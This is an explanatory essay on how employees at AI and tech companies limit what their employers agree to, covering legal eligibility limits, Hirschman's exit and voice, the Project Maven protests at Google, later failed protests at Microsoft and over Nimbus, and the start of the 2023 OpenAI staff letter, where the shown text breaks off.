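# How the people who work at a safety-focused AI lab limit what it can agree to

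## How employees can limit what an AI lab agrees to

Staff leverage is the power of employees to change an organization's decision by making it damaging or impossible to carry out. It matters at AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, because governments want those models for military and intelligence work, and some of the people who build them object to parts of that work. Their objections may leave a lab's management unable to sign an agreement it wants.

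A lab needs particular employees to carry out the agreements it signs. If it agrees to adapt a model for a military network, engineers have to install the model there and researchers have to adjust its training. Management cannot deliver the work if these employees refuse to do it, quit, or are legally barred from it.

### Willingness, eligibility and disclosure

A lab faces a willingness limit when staff refuse a task or would leave over it. The limit varies in strength. A few refusals have little effect on a lab because others can take over the work, and management can often shift the limit with money, persuasion or new hires.

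An eligibility limit arises when the law bars some staff from a task, even if they are willing to do it. Some work requires a security clearance, a government decision that a person may see classified information. Other work falls under export rules, which restrict what a lab may show to a "foreign person", broadly someone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident or a protected refugee or asylee. In June 2026, Anthropic cut off its foreign-person employees from two of its Claude models after a Commerce Department order, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026). Higher pay cannot remove this kind of limit. Only the government, which is also the customer for a defence contract, can lift it by granting a clearance or a licence.

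Legal limits and employees' refusals compound. In an invented example, 100 people at a lab can do a certain task. The law bars 50 of them and a fifth of the rest refuse, which leaves 40. Those 40 are also harder to replace than before, so each has more leverage.

Employees can also put pressure on a lab by disclosing what it is doing. They may leak confidential information to the press or the public without permission, or they may act as whistleblowers and report wrongdoing or danger to an authority or in public, which the law sometimes protects. Neither requires them to stop working. The pressure comes from people who learn the news, such as legislators, customers and colleagues. One employee can disclose information alone, whereas a refusal to do the work usually needs many people. Disclosure also tends to come before other forms of protest, because staff cannot object to a contract they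 have never heard of. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) records that Google employees signed open letters against Project Maven, a Pentagon AI contract, and Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, after news of each project had come out.

### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard names to two things a dissatisfied member of an organization can do. Exit means leaving. Voice means staying and objecting, which can be anything from an awkward question at a staff meeting to a strike. Hirschman argued that an employer has more reason to heed a complaint when the person complaining could easily leave. But easy exit also removes the people who would have complained loudest, so a run of resignations can leave management with a more compliant staff.

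Employees can leave a lab because they think objecting from within is useless, and they can do so over its politics as readily as over its products. Metz and Tan (2025), in *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*, reported that the researcher Yao Shunyu left Anthropic for Google partly because Anthropic's executives had publicly labelled China a serious security threat. The dispute did not involve a contract. Yao believed that most people at the company would disagree with such statements, "yet I don't think there is a way for me to stay."

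Employees at technology companies mostly influence decisions informally, since few belong to unions. Anthropic is adding a formal channel. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before it first sells shares to the public, describes a special class of stock for employees other than the co-founders. The stock has no economic rights and gives a vote only on certain limited matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of independent trustees who will generally elect a majority of the board. This gives employees a say in who governs the company, but at most an indirect say in what it sells.

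### Why AI researchers had bargaining power

In 2020, Belfield, then at the University of Cambridge, reviewed about six years of activism by AI researchers and attributed its successes to scarce talent and a shared culture. The paper describes a smaller field than today's and is best read as history, but the subject still falls under those two headings.

Belfield based the argument from scarcity on a definition of bargaining power from labour economics, the "ability to impose costs on the other side for failing to agree", together with the ability to avoid or absorb one's own costs. AI researchers could impose costs because their employers could not easily replace them or carry on with only a few staff. The products also needed constant maintenance, so management could not build up a stock and wait out a dispute. Researchers could absorb their own costs because they could find another well-paid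 job. Belfield cited reports that specialists with little or no industry experience earned between $300,000 and $500,000 a year. Demis Hassabis, the head of the Google lab DeepMind, said in 2019 that "researchers individually have a lot of power" and advised them to vote with their feet. In a small British survey, 16 percent of people working in AI said they had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 percent of all technology workers.

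How scarce the talent really was depended on who was counting. The estimates that Belfield found ran from 22,400 people worldwide to 300,000.

AI researchers are scarce, so losing one hurts a lab, but the lab can survive it. Their shared culture made it likely that many would object to the same thing at once, and that their replacements would object too. They went to the same few conferences, published on the same free websites and signed the same open letters. In April 2018 fifty of them announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, over a research centre's link with an arms company. KAIST soon said it would not work on autonomous weapons.

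Belfield also noted that bargaining favoured employers because workers had no unions, and that non-disclosure agreements kept many workers quiet even after they had left. Open letters against contracts with US immigration agencies had no such clear success in the same period. Those letters came from the same industry, with the same shortage of skilled people, so the shortage alone cannot have been enough for workers to succeed.

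In an appendix, Belfield tried out a stronger description of employees as a "veto player", an actor who must agree to any change. Leading US companies could build autonomous weapons only if the government, the managers and the employees all agreed, but the government and the managers seem to have believed that only the two of them had to. The description fits the surprise of 2018 well. It fits less well as a general rule, because managers can override most staff objections if they accept the consequences. An eligibility limit is closer to a true veto, though the government holds that veto, not the employees.

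Belfield left open whether the supply of talent would catch up with demand and whether the community would hold together as it grew. The number of papers accepted at NeurIPS, the field's main research conference, is a rough measure of supply. It was 1,428 in 2019, according to MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), and 5,823 in 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026). The 2025 papers had more than 25,000 authors. Demand has also grown enormously, so a fourfold rise in papers does not mean that a lab can replace its best people four times as easily, but it does mean that researchers no longer all know one another.

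The evidence on cohesion is mixed. In *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, Reis (2025) cautiously judged, mostly from non-academic sources, that resistance among AI workers seemed to have lessened while their companies took on more military work. Evidence from 2026 suggests more cohesion. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*, found that political donors among OpenAI's staff had sided with a direct competitor. *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that by October, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had joined public campaigns to influence policy. Some of the common culture has evidently survived across companies. But donating is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, so the donations are weak evidence of who would quit.

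### Who the researchers are

How far the eligibility limit reaches depends on how many of a lab's staff come from abroad. The best-known figure, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is that about 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Just Security dates this figure to July 2023, but the data are slightly older. CSET combined lists of the most published, most cited and highest-ranked AI researchers from 2010 to 2021, which yielded 217 people, and checked where they worked as of September 2022. Fifty came from China and fourteen from India. About 74 percent had held university posts while publishing the work, and most were late in their careers or retired, so the figure describes senior academics better than lab staff.

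MacroPolo, a think tank that closed in 2025, used a younger sample made up of people with papers at NeurIPS 2022, and judged each person's origin by where they took their first degree. Among those working at US institutions, 38 percent came from China and 37 percent from the United States, according to ITIF's *AI Is Powering the US Economy, But Who's Powering AI?* (2025). Three years earlier, the shares were 27 and 31 percent. Carnegie, which has taken over the series, found that the Chinese-educated share rose by another 4 percentage points between 2022 and 2025, but it used a much larger sample with its own baseline, so that rise can't be added to the 38 percent.

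Many of these researchers have stayed in the United States. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, found that of 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at US institutions six years later, 41 of them in companies. But they now have more choice of where to work. In Carnegie's 2025 sample, 41 percent of authors worked in China and 34 percent in the United States, compared with 27 percent and 46 percent in 2022.

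Company-level figures are not public, as Just Security notes, and only partial information has come out. Metz and Tan reported that all eleven researchers Meta named for its new Superintelligence Lab in June 2025 were immigrants, and that seven of them were born in China. *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026) reports that 219 people at Anthropic were approved for H-1B visas, which are temporary permits for skilled workers, over the fiscal years 2021 to 2026. That count leaves out people on other visas and may include people who have since left or become permanent residents.

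None of these numbers is a count of foreign persons as export law defines them. A researcher who was born in Beijing and now holds a green card is in the 70 percent but is not a foreign person, though they would generally still be ineligible for a clearance. The published shares therefore overstate how many people the export rules could keep from their work, and outsiders cannot tell by how much.

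Nationality also affects employees' willingness to resign, because those whose right to live in the country depends on a job take a much larger risk by leaving. The Trump administration has proposed ending the 60-day grace period that these workers now have after losing a job. A government can also put pressure on a lab by targeting its foreign staff. According to Rahman, Anthropic warned investors in its S-1 that its positions on AI policy could bring "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel".

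Within any lab, a few people matter far more than the rest. A researcher who knows how a training run works, and whom others would follow to another employer, is worth many ordinary hires. *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Anthropic's S-1 filing described talent as "one of our most important advantages" and said the company needed recruits "who share our mission". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) noted that the listed risks also include one about the reputation of the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Companies list every risk that their lawyers can think of, so the entry is weak evidence of how much Anthropic depends on him.

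### A simple model of the decision

Suppose that a customer offers a lab a contract containing a term that some staff oppose. Let V be the value of the contract to the lab, L the loss it expects from departures if it accepts, and S the penalty it suffers if it refuses. Accepting leaves the lab with V − L. Refusing leaves it with −S. A lab that cares only about these quantities accepts when

V − L > −S, which is the same as L < V + S.

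Staff leverage is the size of L. The table works through some cases, and every number in it is invented.

| Departures if the lab accepts | V | S | L | V + S | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 staff at $2 million each | $200 million | 0 | $200 million | $200 million | Indifferent |
| 10 key staff at $50 million each | $200 million | 0 | $500 million | $200 million | Refuse |
| 10 key staff at $50 million each | $200 million | $2 billion | $500 million | $2.2 billion | Accept |
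| Both groups together | $200 million | $2 billion | $700 million | $2.2 billion | Accept |

With no penalty, losing 100 ordinary employees would exactly cancel the contract's value, and losing one more would make the lab refuse. Losing five key people would also be enough. If ten key people threaten to leave, any penalty S above $300 million outweighs the threat. At $2 billion, the lab would refuse only if it expected to lose more than 44 key people or more than 1,100 others, and it may not employ that many of either. Staff can still win against a penalty this large, but only if so many would leave that L approaches the value of the company itself.

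Penalties in the billions are plausible for a large lab. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. At that rate, a $200 million contract is worth a little more than one day's sales, while a penalty that cut annual sales by 5 percent would cost about $3.4 billion. A supply chain risk designation could have an effect of that size. This is a US government finding that excludes a supplier's product from covered government systems and contracts, and its cost to the supplier depends on how many other customers it deters.

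L is also an estimate, and management has reasons to guess low. If 1,000 people sign a petition and managers expect a tenth of them to resign, they will count 100 departures. More signatures affect the decision only as far as they change that number, so a public pledge to quit, or a rival's open offer of jobs, can matter more. Eligibility affects V instead. If the law bars the only people who can do the work, the lab cannot deliver and V falls towards zero, though the lab may still sign to escape the penalty.

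The model leaves out the convictions of the lab's leaders. Some would refuse a term even if no employee minded, and others would accept it at a loss because they believe in the customer's cause. So when a lab refuses a term its staff objected to, the refusal alone does not show whether the staff's objections or the leaders' convictions were decisive. A leader who wants to refuse may even welcome the objections, since it is easier to tell a general that the engineers will not build something than to refuse personally.

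Reputation is also missing. A disputed contract can put off users and future recruits, and refusing one can attract them. Belfield thought reputation gave employees more leverage over Google, which needs the public's goodwill, than over Palantir, a data-analysis company that relies on large clients.

The last omission is the customer's fear that the lab will later back out. An army that plans around a model has a serious problem if the supplier's staff revolt in the second year, and defence officials have had reason to take that risk seriously since Google let its Project Maven contract lapse. A worried customer may offer less, which lowers V even before management considers departures, or may go to a rival whose staff seem quieter. It may also insist on harder terms, such as an "any lawful use" clause, which lets a government use a model for anything the law permits, with no further limits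 from the supplier.

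## Google and Project Maven, 2018, and the protests that followed

Project Maven is a US Defense Department programme that applies machine learning to drone footage and other intelligence. Google joined it in 2017, the year it began. In June 2018 Google announced that it would leave, after about 4,000 employees signed a letter against the work and about a dozen resigned. It is the best-known case of employees persuading a technology company to give up a military contract.

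### The contract

The US military's roughly 1,100 drones collected vast numbers of images. Google's software was meant to detect and label objects and people in those images so that analysts could more quickly find what mattered. Google stressed that humans would review whatever the software flagged and said that the work would save lives. But the analysts' findings also fed into air strikes. The Intercept (2018) reported that the Pentagon wanted the technology partly to improve its targeting of the Islamic State.

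Google won the work in September 2017 as a subcontractor to ECS Federal, a Virginia company, which helped to conceal Google's involvement. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) quotes internal emails that set out the terms. The deal was worth between $25 million and $30 million, of which Google would get $15 million over 18 months. Its business development staff expected that revenue to grow to $250 million a year and hoped that Maven would lead to other contracts. The Pentagon was also speeding up the security certification of Google's cloud service, and Aileen Black of the defence sales team called this faster certification "priceless". She described Maven as "directly related" to the Pentagon's plans to move to the cloud, which centred on the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a contract worth up to $10 billion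 over ten years.

Under the agreement, neither side could issue a press release without the other's consent. Fei-Fei Li, the chief scientist of Google Cloud, warned colleagues that the story would be "red meat to the media". Black expected the news to get out anyway and suggested that Google announce it on its own terms, but Google never did.

The company later told staff that it was only supplying open-source software, which the military could have used without its help. An internal timeline suggests that it was doing more. In October 2017 a Google team visited Beale Air Force Base in California to meet the analysts who would test the product, and the company's engineers kept adapting the software and its interface to what the military wanted.

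### How staff learned of it, and what they did

Most employees outside the cloud division knew nothing about the contract until February 2018, five months after Google signed it, when questions began to spread on internal message boards. The news sites Gizmodo and The Intercept made it public in March.

Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018) reports that nine influential engineers in the cloud division had already refused to build an "air gap", which physically separates one customer's computers from everyone else's. Agencies that handle secret data often require it. Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, heard the engineers out and postponed the feature, by one account, though by another they only got its scope reduced. Other engineers could have built it, since it was not especially hard. But colleagues celebrated the "Group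 of Nine", and current and former employees told Bloomberg that the boycott had set off the larger protests.

Those protests centred on a letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. Shane and Wakabayashi (2018) reported in *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* that by early April it had more than 3,100 signatures, including those of dozens of senior engineers. The letter began, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." The signers wanted Google to cancel Maven and to adopt a public policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". They also appealed to Google's interests. They expected to hear that Microsoft and Amazon were taking part too, and wrote that this did not make the work "any less risky for Google", because Google depended on the trust of billions of users (quoted in Engadget's *Google employees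 petition CEO to drop out of Pentagon AI project*).

A little over 4,000 people eventually signed the letter. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had roughly 85,000 employees, according to HotHardware's *Google Workers Resign Over Project Maven AI Designed For US Defense Department*, so just under 5 percent of the workforce signed.

More than 700 academics outside Google backed the staff in the *Open Letter in Support of Google Employees and Tech Workers*, published in May by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaign group of scholars. The Tech Workers Coalition, an organization of technology employees, launched a petition asking Microsoft, IBM and Amazon to stay away from defence contracts too, but it had only 199 signatures when the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Tech workers revolt* appeared. Google also faced opposition from DeepMind, the London AI lab it had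 bought in 2014. DeepMind's executives said they were completely opposed to military and surveillance work, and the terms of the sale ruled out military use of the lab's technology, according to a New York Times report excerpted in The Loop's *Google, the Pentagon, and weaponized AI* (2018).

Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud, defended Maven at a staff meeting and hosted debates that included speakers from both sides. But she also told staff that the contract was worth "only" $9 million. She corrected this on 8 June, a week after announcing that Google would leave, and said she had waited because a correction would have leaked and led to more press stories. By then several of the protesters had complained that they could not trust what senior managers said.

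Gizmodo (2018) reported in May that about a dozen employees had resigned, and called these the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, put the number at "dozens", but most other reports agree on roughly twelve. Some of those who left objected to any role for algorithms in potentially lethal work. Others were unhappy with Google's politics more generally, or thought that executives no longer listened. One asked, "if I can't recommend people join here, then why am I still here?" When a company competes for scarce researchers, an employee who stops recommending it hurts its recruiting even before resigning.

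### Google's retreat

On 1 June 2018 Greene told the cloud division that Google would let the contract expire in March 2019 and that there would be "no follow-on to Maven" (Bergen, 2018, *Google Won't Renew Pentagon AI Drone Deal After Staff Backlash*). The signers had asked Google to cancel the contract, but work on Maven continued for nine more months before it ended.

Twelve resignations among 85,000 employees can hardly have forced this decision on their own. According to a Gizmodo report relayed by TOLOnews, Greene said the backlash had been terrible for the company and that Google would not choose to pursue Maven if it were deciding again. Her explanation suggests that Google was more concerned about its reputation with customers and future recruits than about the loss of the people who had already left. Managers may also have feared that many more would resign, although no public record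 shows how many departures they expected.

Google also lost little by leaving. Alphabet took in about $137 billion in 2018, so even the hoped-for $250 million a year would have been less than 0.2 percent of its revenue. The Pentagon did not punish Google for leaving, and Google remained free to compete for other defence work. In the simple model from earlier, V was small and S was close to zero, so modest staff leverage could be enough to make Google leave.

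A week after Greene's announcement, Pichai published a set of AI Principles. Google listed seven aims, such as being "socially beneficial" and being accountable to people, and four kinds of AI that it would not design or deploy:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm;
- weapons, and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly help to do so;
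- surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms";
- technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

Google said that it would not have bid for Maven if the Principles had existed earlier, the NZ Herald reported. But the protesters had asked Google to renounce warfare technology, and it renounced only a narrower category, which it would define for itself. The weapons clause depended on a technology's principal purpose, so it did not obviously cover a general tool that an army also uses for targeting. The surveillance clause did not specify which norms it meant. Pichai said that Google would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training and search and rescue. The sociologist Antonio Casilli, an early signatory of the academics' letter, pointed to this continuing military work in *An open letter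 to tell Google to commit to not weaponizing its technology* (Casilli, 2018).

In October 2018 Google dropped out of the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract. Google said it could not be sure that the work would fit its AI Principles, and that parts of the contract required government certifications it did not have (Fox Business, *Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract*). It added that it would have offered to do some of the work if the Pentagon had not insisted on a single supplier (Android Central, *Google withdraws its bid for Pentagon's $10 billion cloud contract*).

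The protests' effect on Google's JEDI bid is hard to separate from that of the commercial obstacles. Amazon and Microsoft already had the high-level certificates and Google did not, so it might well have lost anyway. But the air gap that the Group of Nine refused to build was one of the features Google needed for such work. If the delay caused by their refusal kept Google from qualifying, those nine people had more effect on JEDI than the 4,000 who signed the letter.

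The protests against Maven were separate from the Google walkout of 1 November 2018, though the two are often confused. The Maven protesters used a petition and resignations, and Google announced its departure from the project five months before the walkout. In the walkout, about 20,000 employees, by the organizers' count, briefly left their offices over the company's handling of sexual harassment. The New York Times had reported that Google paid $90 million to a departing executive whom an employee had accused of sexual misconduct. Google responded to the walkout by ending compulsory arbitration of harassment claims.

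### Maven without Google

The Pentagon continued Maven with other suppliers. It had added $100 million to the project within about a month of the contract becoming public. Microsoft began related work in 2019 for about $30 million, and Amazon in 2020 for about $20 million, according to Data Center Dynamics. In December 2019, The Next Web's *Palantir took over Project Maven* (2019) named Palantir as Google's replacement. The researcher Jack Poulson, who found the Microsoft and Amazon contracts, considers that account too simple. His *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool* pointed out that Maven had always used many kinds of data, from satellite images to social media, and that public records do not show what Amazon and Microsoft went on to do.

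Google kept some ties to the project. In March 2019, The Intercept (2019) obtained an email in which Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, told staff that an unnamed company would take over the image-recognition work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud servers. Google's ethics reviewers had approved the arrangement, which relied on an existing distinction in the AI Principles between building a custom system for a customer and selling a general-purpose tool. That July, some staff told The Intercept (2019) that Google was still helping to bring AI to the military and the police by supporting other companies through its venture arm.

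Palantir's part in Maven has since become very large. Its Maven Smart System combines intelligence from different sources for commanders and speeds up target selection. A five-year contract in May 2024 opened the system to thousands of users at five US combatant commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). In 2025 the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling to more than $1 billion. By September 2026 the system had over 100,000 users, twice as many as in January (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said it had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran.

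The protesters got Google to leave Maven, but there is little sign that its departure held the programme back for long. The programme's growth doesn't measure the work Google gave up, because the 2026 system does far more than label drone footage.

Google returned to defence work gradually. The Pentagon awarded the JEDI cloud contract to Microsoft in 2019 and scrapped it in July 2021 after long disputes with bidders (Nix and Capaccio, 2021). Its successor, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, was open to several suppliers, which removed one of Google's stated objections. In December 2022 Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle each won a share of the new contract, which was worth up to $9 billion (Copp and O'Brien, 2022, *Pentagon cloud contract to be shared by Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle*).

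The weapons pledge lasted until February 2025, a little under seven years. Neowin's *Google no longer promises to refrain from using AI in military weaponry* compared the old and new pages and found that the line on weapons was gone. Google also dropped its pledge on surveillance. In *Responsible AI*, the post announcing the revision, the company said that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that countries were competing to lead in it, and that democracies should lead. It promised to stay consistent with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" and to judge each piece of work by whether the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. The revision replaced a flat exclusion with case-by-case judgments by Google, which has an interest in winning the contracts it is judging.

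The staff of 2018 could not prevent this. Google had written the Principles itself and could change them without asking anyone, and the public statement that contained them gave employees no right to enforce them. In 2026 Google went further and agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Even so, the protesters had won a real concession in about three months. The pledge kept one of the world's strongest AI companies out of weapons work for more than six years.

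### Two protests that failed

In October 2018, after the protests at Google, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote that his company would keep supplying the US military and that employees who objected to a project could ask to move to another. The next month the US Army gave Microsoft a $479 million contract to adapt its HoloLens, a headset that overlays digital images on the wearer's view, for soldiers to use in training and combat.

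In February 2019 a group of employees published a letter demanding that Microsoft cancel the contract, stop developing weapons and set up an independent ethics board. "We did not sign up to develop weapons," they wrote. They also explained why Smith's offer of a transfer did not help them. Engineers had built HoloLens for architects, surgeons and game players, and many had finished their part before the Army contract existed, so transferring would not keep their work out of it. People who train general-purpose AI models have the same problem, since customers decide how to use a model long after training ends.

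No more than a few hundred of Microsoft's roughly 140,000 employees signed the letter. Satya Nadella, the company's chief executive, rejected their demands within days. In 2021 the Army followed up with a production agreement worth up to $21.9 billion over ten years. The headset ran into serious trouble for reasons unconnected with the letter. Soldiers who tested it complained of nausea and headaches, and in 2025 the arms company Anduril took over the programme.

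Google's next large dispute was over Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion under which Google and Amazon have supplied cloud computing to the Israeli government since 2021. In October 2021, more than 90 Google employees and 300 Amazon employees signed an anonymous letter against it, saying the technology would help Israel surveil and displace Palestinians. The campaign against the contract, called No Tech for Apartheid, grew after the war in Gaza began in October 2023. Google maintained that Nimbus was for ordinary government ministries and was not aimed at highly sensitive or classified military work.

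On 16 April 2024 protesters occupied offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California, including that of Thomas Kurian, who had succeeded Greene as head of Google Cloud. Police arrested nine of them that evening. Google fired 28 employees the next day and about 20 more within a week. It said that everyone it fired had taken part in disruptive activity, while the organizers said that some had only been bystanders. Pichai reminded the remaining staff in a memo that "this is a business", and Nimbus continued.

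The headset and Nimbus contracts were both far larger than the $15 million Google was due from Maven. Both companies' leaders had also committed themselves before the protests peaked, whereas in 2018 Google's management seems to have been surprised. Tyler Breisacher, a developer who resigned over Maven, told Bloomberg that managers "weren't expecting it to be as controversial as it was". The later protests were also smaller. Few Microsoft employees signed the letter against the headset, and the Nimbus campaigners who occupied offices were a small group that Google could dismiss without harming its business. They had also broken workplace rules, which made the dismissals easier to defend than firing 4,000 people for signing a letter would have been.

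The Israeli government had also protected itself. Its finance ministry said in 2021 that the terms of Nimbus prevented the suppliers from shutting off services in response to a boycott. A clause like that makes it harder for a company to give in to staff, because leaving would mean breaking the contract, whereas Google could leave Maven by letting its contract expire.

Later protests at Microsoft had a more mixed result. Hossam Nasr, who helped start a campaign there against supplying the Israeli military, lost his job in October 2024, a day after he organized a vigil on the company's campus for people killed in Gaza, according to In These Times' *AI’s Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State*. The protests continued without changing Microsoft's position. Then in August 2025 The Guardian reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone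 calls on Microsoft's servers, and the next month the company cut off some of that unit's services. Smith credited the newspaper's reporting. Staff had objected to the whole relationship for two years, and their pressure may have helped, but Microsoft acted only after the newspaper disclosed a specific use that broke the company's own terms.

### How employers adapted

The Maven protesters had organized on Google's own systems. They learned of the contract from internal message boards, and the letter circulated inside the company. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told a reporter with the same surname that Google had later shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, and that "it is harder to organize internally now" (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). She is a former employee with strong views about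 the company, and Google did not respond to the reporter's request for comment, but her account fits with what Google did in public. In August 2019 new guidelines told staff not to disrupt the workday with political arguments, and that November the company cut its weekly all-staff meeting, where employees could question executives, to once a month.

Another response was to tell employees less. Google had tried this with Maven, but the news leaked. Still, an employer only has to keep most employees from hearing about a contract until management has signed it. A researcher at Google DeepMind told Beatrice Nolan that many colleagues did not know about the company's 2026 Pentagon agreement because nobody had announced it internally. Employees who discover that their managers have kept something from them are less likely to believe them the next time, as Greene's uncorrected $9 million figure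 showed.

Microsoft's offer of transfers differs in that it gives objectors a way out with little disruption to the company. An engineer who moves to another team keeps a clear conscience but gives up any influence over the contract. In Hirschman's terms, the transfer is a small exit that replaces voice. It works best when only a few people want to move and others can take over their work.

Changes in the labour market have given employers more leverage without their planning it. Laura Nolan said that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened technology workers, and that companies now hoped AI might replace some engineers. Google cut about 12,000 jobs in 2023. Leading AI researchers, whom rival labs still compete to hire, have probably lost less leverage than the general engineers who made up most of the Maven protest.

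Michael Brown, who led the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, an office that buys commercial technology for the military, said that Google's leaders had been "caught flat-footed" in 2018 and suggested that they were better prepared by 2021 (Fortune, 2021).

### Should engineers decide?

Many defence officials and analysts thought that Google's employees had been wrong to interfere. The best-known critic was Robert Work, who had started Maven as deputy defense secretary. "I believe the Google employees created an enormous moral hazard for themselves," Work said in June 2018, according to Bloomberg's *Ex-Defense Official ‘Alarmed’ About Google Retreat From AI Plan*. Economists use "moral hazard" for the temptation to take risks when someone else will suffer the consequences. Work argued that the engineers could keep their consciences clear while soldiers and civilians suffered the consequences.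 He accepted that Maven might lead to "us taking a shot" but said that it "could easily save lives", for example by preventing a terrorist attack or a strike on the wrong people.

Work added that the Pentagon had deliberately started with what it considered "the absolute least objectionable thing," according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Former Top Defense Official*. If engineers would not help to sort video, it was hard to see what military work they would accept. He also accused Google of a double standard, arguing in Breaking Defense's *Google Helps Chinese Military, Why Not US?* (2018) that its ventures in China indirectly and inadvertently helped the Chinese armed forces. *AI researchers should help with some military work* (2018), published that month by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, made a similar case.

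These are mostly arguments about consequences, and they would apply equally if Google's directors had refused without any pressure from staff. A separate complaint is that an elected government decides how to defend the country, and a few thousand unelected engineers should not be able to overrule it. Nadella made this argument most directly when he rejected the headset letter in 2019. He told CNN that "we're not going to withhold technology from institutions that we have elected in democracies". Brown made a related complaint about democracy within Google. He said the protesters were fewer than the company's military veterans and their families, yet had "started to dictate an agenda of activism". The signatures don't show whether the protesters spoke for most staff, because 95 percent of the workforce did not sign and nobody knows what most of them thought.

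The usual reply is that declining work does not veto the policy behind it. GZERO Media compared Silicon Valley's refusals to conscientious objection. A conscientious objector refuses to fight but does not claim the right to call off the war, and in 2018 the government remained free to hire someone else, which it promptly did. The company and the Pentagon had also kept Google's part in Maven quiet, so voters could not judge or debate it until the staff exposed it.

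The reply is strong for the employees who resigned or refused to build the air gap, because they withheld only their own labour. It is weaker for the letter, because the signers wanted a rule binding all of Google, including colleagues who would gladly have worked on Maven. The Tech Workers Coalition wanted other large suppliers to refuse as well. If every capable company had refused, the government could not have bought the technology, and declining would in practice have been the same as vetoing.

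A refusal therefore comes closer to a veto when fewer others can do the work. In 2018 many other companies could label drone footage, and Amazon had competed for the contract from the start. Only a handful of companies can build the most capable AI models, so a refusal shared among their staffs would constrain a government far more than Google's did.

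## The OpenAI staff letter of November 2023

In November 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to resign unless the board of directors stepped down and reinstated Sam Altman, the chief executive it had just dismissed. Altman was back within five days. The protests at Google and Microsoft never had that level of support. But OpenAI's staff overruled a nonprofit board whose job was to put the organization's mission before profit, rather than resisting a customer or a contract.

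### From dismissal to return

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit in 2015. By 2023 it sold its products through a company with outside investors, but the nonprofit's board still controlled that company and had no duty to make money for the investors. The nonprofit's stated mission was to make sure that advanced AI benefits everyone.

As Field recounts in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, four of the six directors signed a document dismissing Altman on Thursday 16 November. They were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, the head of the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a strategy director at CSET. They appointed Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive.

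The board announced Altman's dismissal on Friday. It said that he had not been "consistently candid" with it but gave no examples. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, learned of the dismissal about a minute before the public did. Greg Brockman, whom the board had removed as its chairman, quit the same day, and three senior researchers followed.

Over the weekend hundreds of employees posted hearts online to support Altman, while the directors looked for alternatives. Toner testified that the board had discussed merging with Anthropic and making Dario Amodei chief executive, according to Lopatto, who covered the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI for The Verge. Sutskever opposed the merger and later recalled that the talks ended quickly because Anthropic saw practical obstacles. On Sunday night the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the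 streaming site Twitch. Hours later Satya Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman, "together with colleagues", would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft, as Fortune (2023) reported.

The staff letter became public on Monday 20 November. The signers said they were "unable to work for or with people that lack competence, judgment and care", according to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. They said they might move to Microsoft unless every director resigned and Altman returned. Microsoft, they wrote, "has assured us there are positions for all OpenAI employees".

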